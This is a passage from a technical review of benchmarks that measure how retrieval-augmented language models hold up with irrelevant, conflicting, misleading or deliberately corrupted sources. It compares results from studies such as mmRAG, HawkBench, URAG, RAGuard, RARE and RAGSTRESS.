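Retrieval helped the small models most. The larger ones gained a lot only on SimpleQA. On the other two sets, which cover science and computing, they gained almost nothing or lost a little. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models already contain most of the knowledge those two sets test. MassiveDS consists largely of public text, much of which is probably in the models' training data. A company's private manuals probably aren't, so these results don't suggest that a strong model can answer questions about them without retrieval.

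On SimpleQA, scores depended heavily on the source. Wikipedia was the best single source for every model, even when the questions based on it were excluded. GPT-4o's score rose 24% with Wikipedia alone but fell by 16% to 28% with any one of the other nine sources. Qwen3 32B lost 86% of its score when it searched only PubMed. In the notation used for the no-degradation rate, $h$, the share of known answers that retrieval spoils, was therefore at least 0.86. These losses occurred even though the prompt included a warning that the passages might be unrelated to the question.

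GPT-4o's score on MMLU, by contrast, fell by only 1% or 2% whichever single source it searched. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, so a model can't copy a wrong name from an irrelevant passage. Testing robustness only on the exams would have missed how much a wrong source can lower a model's score.

No single source was best on all six sets. For example, web pages did best on SciQ and Wikipedia did best on SimpleQA. But searching all the sources at once did at least as well as the best single source, to the nearest percent, for all seven models on SimpleQA, SciQ and MMLU. Searching all of them seems to be a good default when the right source is unknown.

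Reranking added little. Xu and colleagues retrieved 30 passages and kept the five that a reranker scored highest. GPT-4o's gain on SimpleQA rose from 35% to 39%, and its result on MMLU did not change. A few gains rose more, such as Llama 3.2 3B's on SciQ, which went from 29% to 41%. They concluded that better retrieval through reranking isn't enough. This is true of the reranker they tried, but a reranker can't recover a passage missing from the first 30, so the experiment doesn't show how much a better first search would help.

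### Text, tables and a knowledge graph

In the *mmRAG* experiment, searching the whole collection usually made answers worse. The collection contains 91,000 documents, split into 3.2 million pieces. Of the six question sets, two go with ordinary text, two with tables that have accompanying text, and two with Freebase, a knowledge graph (a network of facts about people, places and things). The researchers turned the facts about each person, place or thing into a text document so that the same retriever could search all the material.

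They then compared searching the whole collection with searching only the documents that belong to each question's original set. Three ordinary retrievers, two answering models and six question sets gave 36 comparisons. Searching the whole collection lowered the score in 32 of them, and the four exceptions were all on TriviaQA. The table shows scores from 0 to 100, averaged over the retrievers and models.

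| Question set | Source | Own source only | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Text | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| TriviaQA | Text | 48.1 | 48.6 |
| OTT | Tables and text | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| TAT | Financial tables and text | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| CWQ | Knowledge graph | 38.7 | 31.8 |
| WebQSP | Knowledge graph | 36.5 | 25.1 |

The *mmRAG* results don't really contradict those of *RAG in the Wild*. Each *mmRAG* question came from a dataset with a source known to answer it, so adding other sources mostly added competing material. Few of the questions in *RAG in the Wild* came with such a source.

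Scores fell most on the knowledge graph questions, but distracting passages may not be the main reason. The benchmark includes a perfect retriever, which always returns the passages that the language model judges had rated most relevant. Even with this retriever, GLM-4-Plus's score on WebQSP fell from 54.1 to 44.4 when the search widened to all sources. About 69% of the WebQSP questions have a relevant passage among the Natural Questions documents, so Wikipedia text often replaced the Freebase facts. A Wikipedia passage may discuss the right person without stating the answer. It may also word the answer differently from Freebase, and exact matching would then reject a correct reply.

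The no-degradation rate would rank these sources misleadingly. GLM-4-Plus answered 62.4% of the TriviaQA questions correctly without retrieval and 53.0% with BM25 over the whole collection, so its no-degradation rate was at most 0.906. On the OTT questions about tables, it answered only 6.3% correctly without retrieval. Retrieval could not degrade the other answers, so the rate was at least 0.937, even though the model answered only 13.8% correctly with BM25.

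### Sending each question to the right source

If the wrong source does harm and the right one is in the collection, a system could choose a source before it searches, which is called routing. Xu and colleagues tested routing on MMLU and MMLU-Pro by giving Qwen3 models of three sizes a short description of each of the ten sources and asking them to pick one or choose no retrieval. Neither a plain prompt nor a prompt to reason first consistently beat searching every source. Routing often did worse than searching every source and occasionally did worse than no retrieval, and larger models were no better at it.

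Xu and colleagues also show how well a perfect router would do, and this upper bound is much higher. Luck probably inflates it, as with any choice of the best answer in hindsight. A model guessing at random among four options would get at least one of eleven independent attempts right 96% of the time.

The same problem affects their count of questions that only one source could solve. On MMLU-Pro, each of the ten sources was the only one to solve between 1.8% and 2.9% of the questions for Llama 3.1 8B, roughly the even spread that luck would produce. On SimpleQA, Wikipedia was the only source to solve 23.8% of the questions and PubMed the only one to solve 0.07%, a difference too large to be luck. A router would have had much more to gain on SimpleQA than on the exams where they tested it.

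In the *mmRAG* experiments, a prompted language model generally chose sources better than a router that compared the question with descriptions of the datasets, but it still fell noticeably short of perfect routing.

Training a router on examples seems to work better than prompting one. The best evidence comes from Meta's CRAG benchmark, which covers films, music, finance, sports and general questions. It supplies up to 50 web pages per question and a simulated interface to a knowledge graph of 2.6 million entries. *ER-RAG* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) stored this graph's data in ordinary databases and added Wikipedia as another source. For each training question, the researchers recorded which sources led to a right answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to choose one of those sources, then trained it further to prefer the fastest.

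They also tested the trained system on CompMix, a set of mixed-source questions, without retraining it. A language model judged whether the answers were correct.

| What Llama 3 8B received | CRAG | CompMix |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.4% | 57.2% |
| Web pages only | 44.4% | 76.5% |
| Results from all sources | 55.2% | 73.6% |
| Results from the selected source | 58.3% | 77.3% |
| Results from the best source in hindsight | 73.4% | 86.7% |

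On CRAG, selecting a source beat putting everything in the input by 3.1 points. That is about 38 of the 1,212 test questions, so chance could account for part of the difference. Selection did worse on sports questions, where the system got 53.7% right, compared with 57.4% when everything was in the input.

The CompMix results show more clearly that adding an unsuitable source can lower performance. The databases from CRAG suit CompMix questions poorly, and a system that used every source did worse than one that used only web pages. The selection model was trained on CRAG, but it used the databases less on CompMix and slightly outperformed the web-only system. A company could train a similar model if it had a record of which source answered each past question.

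Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Source Knowledge Pruning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also used CRAG and also found prompting too weak for choosing sources. They let models answer "I don't know", so wrong answers can be counted separately from missing ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Sources | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Five web pages | 24.8% | 22.7% |
| Structured data | 32.4% | 11.7% |
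| Both | 40.0% | 22.3% |
| Both, after removing unsuitable sources and passages | 44.6% | 21.2% |

Adding web pages to the structured data produced 7.6 points more right answers and 10.6 points more wrong ones. If a wrong answer harms a company as much as a right one helps it, the structured data alone is the better choice, with a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 20.7 against 17.7 for both sources. An accuracy score would favour using both. Removing unsuitable material raises the net score for both sources to 23.3, which makes the combination the better choice.

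### When a change of source matters

A new source can also make little difference. Zhang and colleagues trained Atlas-XL with a 2017 copy of Wikipedia and then replaced it with a 2018 copy. Accuracy fell from 58.8% to 56.9% on Natural Questions and from 75.5% to 75.1% on TriviaQA. Most of the relevant facts were presumably the same in both copies.

Earlier training with the 2017 copy still affected the model. A model trained with the 2018 copy from the start got 62.2% on Natural Questions, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to memorised passages. They gave the right 2018 passages to a model trained with the 2017 copy and then the 2018 copy, and 76% of its wrong answers overlapped with the corresponding 2017 passages, compared with 30% for the model trained only with the 2018 copy.

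For the company with the manuals, a new edition that changes a few pages is probably a minor change of this kind, except on the questions those pages answer. Moving from Wikipedia to the manuals is a major change, because the model knows far fewer of the answers and the retriever may not suit the material. The company could use public benchmarks to shortlist models, but it should compare retrievers on its own documents. It should test again when it adds a source such as a product database or a customer forum, and count the new wrong answers as well as the new right ones.

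## Experiments that change the task

A short factual answer usually depends on one fact, which a single bad passage can displace. Long explanations, verdicts on claims, conversations and repeated searches can go wrong in other ways. The drop on WixQA is weak evidence about these other failures, because the task, the source and the scoring all changed at once.

An early benchmark, *KILT* (2020), made tasks easier to compare by putting eleven datasets on one copy of Wikipedia. According to *CorpusBrain* (2022), such datasets had previously used different versions of Wikipedia or entirely different collections. KILT extends beyond open-domain question answering to fact checking, dialogue, slot filling (completing a fact about a person or thing) and entity linking (finding the page that a name refers to), but Wikipedia is still the only source for all of these tasks.

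### Four levels of question about the same texts

*HawkBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied both. Its 1,600 questions cover 229 texts from eight domains: four kinds of textbook (technology, science, art and humanities), novels, academic papers, financial reports and legal contracts. Each domain has 50 questions at each of four levels.

| Level | What the system has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
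| 1 | Find a fact the question asks for directly | OpenAI's most recent model |
| 2 | Work out what the question refers to, then find the fact | Recent advances by "the company that proposed MLA" |
| 3 | Piece together an explanation from several passages | How recent techniques help models process long inputs |
| 4 | Give an overall account from loosely connected material | How recent techniques have affected a research community |

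GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 drafted the benchmark's questions and answers, and three PhD students then checked them, although the paper calls the benchmark human-labelled. The students discarded 7% of the drafts at level 1 and 25% to 29% at the other levels. At those other levels, they also edited 41% to 48% of the answers. Many reference answers therefore appear to keep a language model's wording.

Qian and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with several ways of using the texts. Plain RAG supplied the top five passages. HyDE wrote a hypothetical answer and searched with that, while RQ-RAG split the question into sub-questions. MemoRAG processed the whole text into a memory in advance, and GraphRAG processed it into a graph. The last method put the whole text in the input.

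Scores at levels 1 and 2 measure word overlap. At levels 3 and 4, a language model counts how many sentences in the reference answer are supported by the response, and how many sentences in the response fit the reference answer.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 57.5 | 38.6 | 27.3 | 18.3 |
| HyDE | 73.5 | 44.5 | 28.0 | 18.4 |
| RQ-RAG | 73.6 | 46.8 | 28.6 | 17.4 |
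| MemoRAG | 50.2 | 37.3 | 34.1 | 35.0 |
| GraphRAG | 57.4 | 37.0 | 32.5 | 28.7 |
| Whole text | 12.9 | 11.5 | 24.0 | 33.2 |

The best method changed with the task, with RQ-RAG first on facts (level 1) and MemoRAG first on explanations (level 4). Of the ten possible pairs of the five retrieval methods, nine reversed order between these levels (Kendall's tau of −0.8), although two of those pairs were nearly tied at level 1. Choosing the top method on short questions would have meant using the worst of the five at level 4. The winner at level 4 also depends on the scoring, since GraphRAG beat MemoRAG on Rouge-L, a measure of shared wording.

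Much of this reversal may come down to how much text the model reads. Qian and colleagues also ran plain RAG with different numbers of passages:

| Passages | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7 | 34.0 | 21.7 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 57.5 | 38.6 | 27.3 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 44.4 | 33.5 | 20.8 |
| 50 | 28.4 | 22.8 | 30.4 | 34.7 |

Plain RAG came within three points of the best method at every level when it used the best number of passages for that level. This comparison slightly favors plain RAG, because the best number is known only in hindsight and HyDE and RQ-RAG might also have improved with ten passages. But MemoRAG took about 21 times as long as plain RAG on level 4 questions, so a company might reasonably try changing the number of passages first.

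These scores measure answer quality, but they can also set an upper limit on robustness. A question can lose at most 100 points, so if the average fell by 42.9 points at level 1, at least 42.9% of the questions got worse between 10 and 50 passages. At most 57.1% could count as successes at 50 passages under retrieval size robustness (RSR). The average rise of 13.9 points at level 4 sets no such limit, because some answers may have got worse while others improved by more.

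There is a simple reason why the number of facts in an answer matters. Suppose that adding documents displaces each correct fact with probability $\varepsilon$, independently, and improves nothing. An answer with $n$ facts then comes through untouched with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.03 and the score drops with every lost fact, the no-degradation rate is 0.97 for an answer with one fact and 0.74 for an answer with ten, although both lose only 3% of their facts on average. In practice, extra documents can also supply facts the model would have missed, and a long explanation has room for more of them. Retrieval can therefore improve long answers on average even though they are more likely than short ones to lose a fact.

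### Robustness across eight tasks

*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks and measures the model's uncertainty as well as its accuracy. Its multiple-choice questions are adapted from eight datasets. The model judges health claims in HealthVer, scientific claims in SciFact and claims made in conversation in DialFact. It chooses a missing piece of Python code in ODEX, the message that describes a code change in LCA, and the right summary in Multi-News. The other two datasets are OlympiadBench, which contains competition mathematics, and CRAG, the question set used in the routing experiments.

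The conversion makes uncertainty easier to define. A technique called conformal prediction selects a set of options that should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. The researchers first run the system on calibration questions with known answers, to see how little probability it sometimes gives to the right option. This fixes a threshold $\hat q$. If $p_c(x)$ is the probability of option $c$ on a new question $x$, the set is

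$$S(x)=\{c : 1-p_c(x)\le \hat q\}$$

With a threshold of 0.85, for example, an option is included in the set if its probability is at least 0.15. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 give a set of two options, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a set of one. The model gives the same answer in both cases but is less certain in the first. Nguyen and colleagues average the set sizes from this rule and a second one, which adds an option's probability to those of all the options ranked above it.

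They don't report a no-degradation rate, but they separately report how plain RAG did on the questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly without retrieval, which is enough to calculate the rate as $1-mh$.

| Dataset | Right without retrieval ($m$) | Right with retrieval | Known answers spoiled ($h$) | No-degradation rate | Set size without and with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 2.62, 2.65 |
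| ODEX | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.66, 1.69 |
| LCA | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 4.64, 2.46 |
| SciFact | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 2.59, 1.94 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 3.48, 3.54 |
| CRAG | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 2.61, 2.29 |
| Multi-News | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 2.94, 2.77 |
| DialFact | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 2.55, 2.05 |

The rates range only from 0.87 to 0.96, but retrieval spoils between 4% and 35% of known answers. ODEX and LCA have almost the same rate, although retrieval spoiled known answers seven times as often on LCA. Guessing accounts for some of the spoiled answers. On Multi-News, the model has to pick the summary that fits a document it can't see without retrieval, so many of its correct first answers were probably lucky guesses.

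The same figures, from seven retrieval methods that all used Llama 3.1 8B, provide a rough check on whether robustness rankings carry over between tasks, which accuracy scores can't settle. Of the 16 pairs of methods that weren't tied, 15 ranked in the same order on the health claims and the claims from conversations. Only 6 of 17 did on the health claims and the news summaries. The rankings therefore carried over between the two tasks that require a verdict, but not from health claims to summaries. The second comparison is weak evidence because the methods differed by only about ten questions on the summaries. Both comparisons are also between retrieval methods on one small model from 2024, and a buyer may care more about differences between models.

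### Accurate but uncertain

The more accurate methods in URAG generally also had lower uncertainty (a correlation of −0.76 between accuracy and set size). The exceptions matter to a company that wants its assistant to pass doubtful questions to a person. On HealthVer, plain retrieval raised accuracy by nine points, but the sets still held an average of 2.65 of the three possible verdicts, so ruling out even one would usually have been unsafe.

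A clearer exception is REPLUG, a method that runs the model once per passage and averages the probabilities. It was 73% accurate on LCA, close to plain RAG's 76%, but its sets averaged 4.63 options, compared with 2.46 for plain RAG. When passages support different answers, averaging spreads the probability across them, even if the right option is still the most probable.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the link between accuracy and certainty "breaks under retrieval noise". They tested this by adding ten irrelevant documents to the ten that each method had retrieved. With plain RAG, accuracy fell from 76% to 22% on LCA and from 72% to 47% on DialFact, and the sets grew on both. On ODEX, which the model could mostly answer without help, neither accuracy nor set size changed much. Accuracy and certainty therefore moved together within each task. Comparing methods gives the conclusion some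 support. On noisy DialFact, RAT was the most accurate method but had larger sets than plain RAG (52% accuracy and a set size of 2.49, against 47% and 2.36). Higher accuracy therefore need not mean lower uncertainty, but the effect of adding noise is not the best evidence for this.

The noise test measures robustness, since only the added documents changed. On LCA, more than half the questions went from right to wrong. The no-degradation rate would still be at least 0.79, because the model answered only 21% of questions correctly without retrieval. Some of the damage may come from lost text rather than misreading. A method called Fusion, which fell from 82% to 22%, cuts off its retrieved text at 4,000 tokens, so irrelevant documents may have pushed useful ones out.

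A model can also hedge on verdict tasks by choosing "not enough information". Nguyen and colleagues built a version of DialFact that uses health documents instead of Wikipedia for retrieval, and told the model to use only the documents provided. A model that followed this instruction would often have to choose "not enough information", but the answer key still lists the verdict that the original evidence supports. A low score could therefore mean either that the documents confused the model or that it followed the instruction.

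### Conversations

A wrong answer in a conversation can affect later answers. Suppose a customer asks which subscription includes a feature, and the assistant names the wrong one. When the customer then asks "how do I cancel it?", many systems use the conversation so far to rewrite the question so that it makes sense by itself. The rewritten question contains the wrong subscription, so even a perfect retriever would fetch the wrong article.

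If retrieval causes errors in 5% of answers, independently of one another, about a third of eight-turn conversations contain at least one such error. If each error also causes one in the next answer half the time, the share of answers with these errors rises towards 9.5% as the conversation continues. But a user who notices a mistake can correct it, which a benchmark of single questions does not allow.

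In *MTRAG*, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) had annotators hold 110 conversations with a live RAG system about Wikipedia articles, personal finance, government pages and a cloud provider's technical documentation. In each of the 842 test items, a system receives the conversation so far and must write the next reply. The annotators had repaired the assistant's answers on 92% of the turns, so systems start from a corrected history and MTRAG can't measure errors carried over from earlier replies.

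It does show that search gets harder after the first question. With query rewriting and the best of three retrievers, the top five results included 89% of the relevant passages for first questions and 47% for later ones. References to earlier turns, such as "it", explain little of the gap, because later questions that made sense on their own still reached only 48%. The first questions came from existing datasets or from chosen documents, which may have made them easier to match.

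Katsis and colleagues also tested robustness directly, by giving models one or two relevant passages, then the same passages padded out to five with other search results. A panel of language model judges scored seven of the nine models 2 to 5 points lower (out of 100) with the padding, and the two smaller Llama models 2 points higher. Faithfulness, a separate measure of whether the passages support the response, did not fall for any model. The extra passages seem to have made answers less complete or less relevant, but not less faithful.

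A successor, *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), has 666 conversations and adds the websites of banks and telecoms companies. The best retriever found 32% of the relevant passages for banking and 39% for telecoms, compared with an average of 52% in the other domains. Rosenthal and colleagues suspect this is partly because different companies have similar pages. A company with separate manuals for similar products could have the same problem.

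Some of the questions are too vague to have one answer, and the right reply is to list the possible answers or ask what the user means. Models did consistently badly on these because they tended to answer only one reading of the question. Covering several readings could also improve robustness, since such a reply changes less when a passage favours one of them. The newer models did better on questions the documents can't answer. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3 often replied that they didn't know, while none of the models in the earlier study handled these questions well.

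Rosenthal and colleagues compared replies written from the right passages with replies written from search results. The answer quality score of GPT-OSS-120B, the best model, fell from 0.76 with the right passages to 0.65 with search results. Irrelevant passages may not explain the whole drop, because the search also missed passages that the model needed.

The newest results come from a 2026 competition based on these benchmarks. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports that when the organisers supplied the right passages, the winner among 26 teams scored 0.78, against a baseline of 0.64. Elchafei, Emam and colleagues (2026), in *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, scored 0.32 with their own retrieval. The systems differ, so the gap can't be attributed to retrieval alone. The score is also a harmonic mean, which weak components pull down. One component of the 0.32, a language model's comparison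 of the system's answers with the reference answers, was 0.65.

### Searching again after a bad search

An agent that searches repeatedly can recover from bad results by trying another query. If each search has a 20% chance of finding a needed document, at least one of ten independent searches will find it 89% of the time. Real searches by one agent are less independent, since a wrong assumption can shape all of them.

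In *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), agents answer 830 questions by searching a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. The answers are short, but each one requires about six supporting documents on average. The collection also has about 76 documents per question that look relevant but don't help. Chen and colleagues ran the same agents with BM25 and with a much stronger dense retriever.

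| Agent | Right with BM25 | Right with dense retriever | Relative loss with BM25 | Searches with BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 20% | 23 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 22% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 57% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 59% | 10 |

The agents that searched most lost the smallest share of their accuracy with the weaker retriever. Later searches may make up for poor results from earlier ones, but GPT-5 and o3 were also better at these questions in general. Testing one model with different limits on the number of searches would separate the two explanations. All of these models are at least a year old.

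Repeated search also reduces robustness, because irrelevant results accumulate. Each search returned up to five extracts of 512 tokens, so 23 searches could add about 59,000 tokens. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, note that every result normally stays in the agent's input until the agent finishes. Their system searches long passages but shows the agent only the best-matching snippet from each, roughly a tenth of the passage, and leaves out repeats. They report that it was more accurate than two earlier systems with each of three models, on BrowseComp-Plus and two successors with up to 553 million documents. They did not retrain the models, so some of what looks like a model's robustness may depend on the software around it.

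Small agents still do badly on BrowseComp-Plus. In *CAFE* (2026), the best version of a 7-billion-parameter model got 7.7% of the answers exactly right, even after training meant to improve its searching.

All of these agent results are accuracy figures, and the usual robustness measures fit repeated search poorly. The no-degradation rate will again be close to 1 if a model can answer almost none of the questions without retrieval. RSR and retrieval order robustness assume that the experimenter chooses how many documents the model sees and in what order, but here both depend largely on the agent's own queries.

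## Experiments with faulty or conflicting sources

The collections discussed so far differ in subject and format, but most of their content is accurate. Volunteers regularly edit Wikipedia and tend to remove obvious errors and contradictions. A company's files may not get this attention. An old price list can be stored with the new one, two departments can describe the same refund policy differently, and a customer forum can contain confidently worded advice that doesn't work.

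Researchers have tested systems on faulty or conflicting sources by collecting misleading text that people had already written, altering accurate text in controlled ways, or planting false documents as an attacker would. Systems often do much worse on these tests than with ordinary retrieval from Wikipedia, where every model in Cao and colleagues' first edition scored above 80% on robustness.

### Misleading posts from Reddit

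*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGuard, a fact-checking benchmark whose misleading documents come from real online discussions. It contains 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024, about half of them true, with verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. For each claim, GPT-4 generated keywords, and a Google search restricted to Reddit supplied up to ten posts, for a total of 16,331.

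They then labelled each post by its effect on GPT-4, which read the post and judged the claim. They called a post supporting if GPT-4's verdict matched PolitiFact's and misleading if it didn't. About 16% of the posts were supporting and 11% were misleading, and GPT-4 classed the rest as unrelated to the claim. A misleading post need not contain a false statement. In one example, the post and the claim refer to different years, and the model mistakes this for a contradiction.

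Eight models judged whether the claims were true, first without any posts and then with the top one or five posts from a search of the whole collection. The last column of the table shows the results when the models received only posts labelled misleading for the claim they were judging.

| Model | No posts | One post | Five posts | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 56.9% | 52.7% | 49.7% | 44.0% |
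| Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 59.4% | 61.4% | 36.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1% | 56.7% | 57.6% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

Every model did worse with search results than without them, but the losses varied greatly. With five posts, DeepSeek R1 lost 12 points, so its no-degradation rate was at most 0.88. o4-mini lost only half a point, or about 14 claims, which could easily be due to chance.

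Retrieving more posts did not consistently do more harm. The search returned at least one misleading post for 21% of claims when it retrieved one post and for 45% when it retrieved five. Yet four of the eight models were more accurate with five posts than with one, perhaps because the extra results also included supporting posts.

Some of the losses may have little to do with misleading content. Only 36% of the claims have any supporting post, so the search often had nothing useful to find. Zeng and colleagues also counted any reply other than the allowed verdicts as wrong. The prompt warned that the posts might be unrelated or incorrect, but a model that cautiously replied that they did not settle the matter would have lost accuracy.

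The last column shows the largest losses, with every model scoring below 50% on a choice between two verdicts. But the researchers selected these posts because GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict after reading them, and it might have misjudged some of the claims without them. The low scores therefore probably reflect harder claims as well as the effect of the posts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly agreed with the labels on a sample (0.79 and 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the labels are not peculiar to GPT-4.

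Corrective RAG, a method designed to correct bad search results, did not help either. It grades the retrieved documents and searches the web when it has little confidence in them. It searched the web in 70% of cases. An older model, Llama 2, got 51% of the claims right without documents and 37% with this method. General web pages apparently added more noise, because they rarely settle a detailed political claim.

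People did better in a small test with 64 claims. Two participants with little political knowledge were more accurate when they could read the posts, and two with PhD-level expertise in related fields did about equally well with and without them. Four people are too few for a firm comparison, but their results suggest that the posts don't make the claims impossible to judge.

In the example of the company with the manuals, RAGuard's setup is most like having the assistant search only the customer forum. The company would normally include the manuals too, and RAGuard doesn't test how well a model weighs a forum post against an authoritative page.

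### Altered questions and passages in specialised reports

Researchers who start with accurate text and alter it can compare the two versions, which they can't do with a misleading Reddit post. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), a different group, took this approach with specialised documents in *RARE*. They list 527 documents: 199 annual company filings, 114 OECD economic surveys, and 214 reports on housing and community programmes funded by the US government.

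A largely automatic process produced 48,295 questions from these documents. GPT-4.1 extracted facts from the passages, a program linked facts that share a subject, such as a person or company, and a language model wrote questions about them. Claude 3.5 Haiku filtered out the poor questions. Because the process needs little human work, researchers can repeat it when new reports appear, before models can memorise the answers. However, some questions about linked facts may be unlike anything a person would ask. The instructions given to the question-writing model include an example about which "forward-looking tax trajectory" would cut the main driver of transport emissions.

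The researchers altered the questions by introducing typing errors, swapping individual words, changing the grammar or adding irrelevant information. They altered the passages by deleting the answer or by having a language model translate the text into another language and back, which changes the wording but should keep the answer. They also replaced the right passage with the top three results from each of three retrievers.

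To count as robust, a model that can answer a question without retrieval must still answer it correctly whatever passage it receives. If the model can't answer without retrieval, it must give the right answer when the passage contains it and reply "no such info" otherwise. The table shows how often models met this standard on 6,000 test questions. The overall score covers every combination of altered questions and passages.

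| Model | Overall | Altered questions | Altered passages | Real search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% | 54.9% | 47.2% | 33.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.2% | 62.7% | 50.6% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.6% | 57.5% | 44.6% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 55.5% | 58.4% | 49.0% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.6% | 58.6% | 49.9% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 55.7% | 63.1% | 46.9% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 49.8% | 56.3% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
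| GPT-4.1 mini | 42.2% | 61.2% | 39.5% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.2% | 64.5% | 43.8% | 57.6% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that models consistently do worst with altered passages. This is true of seven of the nine models, but Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini did worse with real search results. Larger models were usually more robust, though the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 had the best overall score. The models did best on the company filings and worst on the economic surveys, and they generally did worse on questions that link several facts than on questions about a single fact.

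These scores are far lower than the no-degradation rates reported elsewhere, but they use a stricter measure. If a model can't answer a question without documents and then misreads an accurate passage, the result counts as a success under the no-degradation rate but as a failure under *RARE*. A score of 60% can therefore reflect difficult questions as much as sensitivity to the alterations.

The prompt also conflicts with the scoring. The prompt restricts models to the passages, but the scoring requires a remembered answer if the model has one. Suppose a model can recall a company's 2024 sales and receives the company's filing with that figure deleted. If it follows the prompt and replies "no such info", it fails the test. The prompt and the scoring reflect opposite sides of the disagreement between Shen and colleagues and Park and Lee. This conflict might help explain why GPT-4.1 had the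 best score on altered questions but did worse than all four Qwen models on altered passages. However, it affects only questions that a model can answer from memory, and there may be few of these for reports this recent.

### Controlled damage to a reference collection

In *RARE*, passages with the answer deleted withhold information but don't state anything false. *RAGSTRESS* (preprint, 6 October 2026) compares missing or unhelpful information with outright errors. Yang, Ma and Du turned each of the 14,042 test questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into a short reference article that states the right option. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote twelve damaged versions of each article, for a total of 182,546 documents including the originals.

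There are four types of damage. Factual corruption replaces the right answer with a plausible wrong one. Contradiction leaves the right answer in place but adds a statement that another option is correct. A numeric typo changes a number, for example from 100 to 1,000, without changing the letter of the right option. "Relevance poisoning" adds two or three off-topic sentences. Each type comes in subtle, moderate and obvious versions.

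Five models answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions. A filter limited each search to articles with one type of damage at one severity, while the retriever, the prompt and the number of articles (five) stayed the same. The prompt did not warn the models that articles might be wrong. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the three severities for conditions that have them.

| Articles the model could retrieve | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
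|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Undamaged | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Off-topic sentences added | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Numeric typo | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
| Contradiction | 51.0% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| Factual corruption | 52.2% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| All versions together | 82.4% | 95.0% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |

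All five models were nearly perfect with undamaged articles, so a test using only those articles would have shown almost no difference between them. Factual corruption lowered their accuracy by 25 to 71 points. In that condition, the only article written for a question gives the wrong answer, so a model can be right only by contradicting it. Claude Opus 4.6 did this far more often than Qwen3 32B, although Qwen3 had answered more questions correctly without retrieval.

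The off-topic sentences did little harm, but this doesn't show that the models can ignore irrelevant search results, because the article still contained the right answer. An irrelevant passage from a real search usually lacks it.

The severity of factual corruption changed accuracy by only a few points. For four of the five models, moderate contradictions lowered accuracy the most. Claude Sonnet 4 got 41% right with moderate contradictions and about 56% with either subtle or obvious ones. A half-plausible contradiction may be harder to dismiss than a blatant one, but nobody checked whether people would order the three levels of severity as Claude 3 Haiku did.

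The choice of measure also affects which model looks more robust. Yang and colleagues mainly measure how far accuracy falls from its level with undamaged articles. On this measure, factual corruption hurt Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B about equally (71 and 70 points). Qwen3 32B's no-degradation rate, however, was at most 0.47, because its accuracy fell from 83.1% without retrieval to 29.9% with the corrupted articles. Llama 3.1 8B's rate was at least 0.57, because it answered only 42.3% of questions correctly without retrieval. The no-degradation rate would rank Llama as clearly more robust, even though it got slightly fewer questions right than Qwen with the same corrupted articles.

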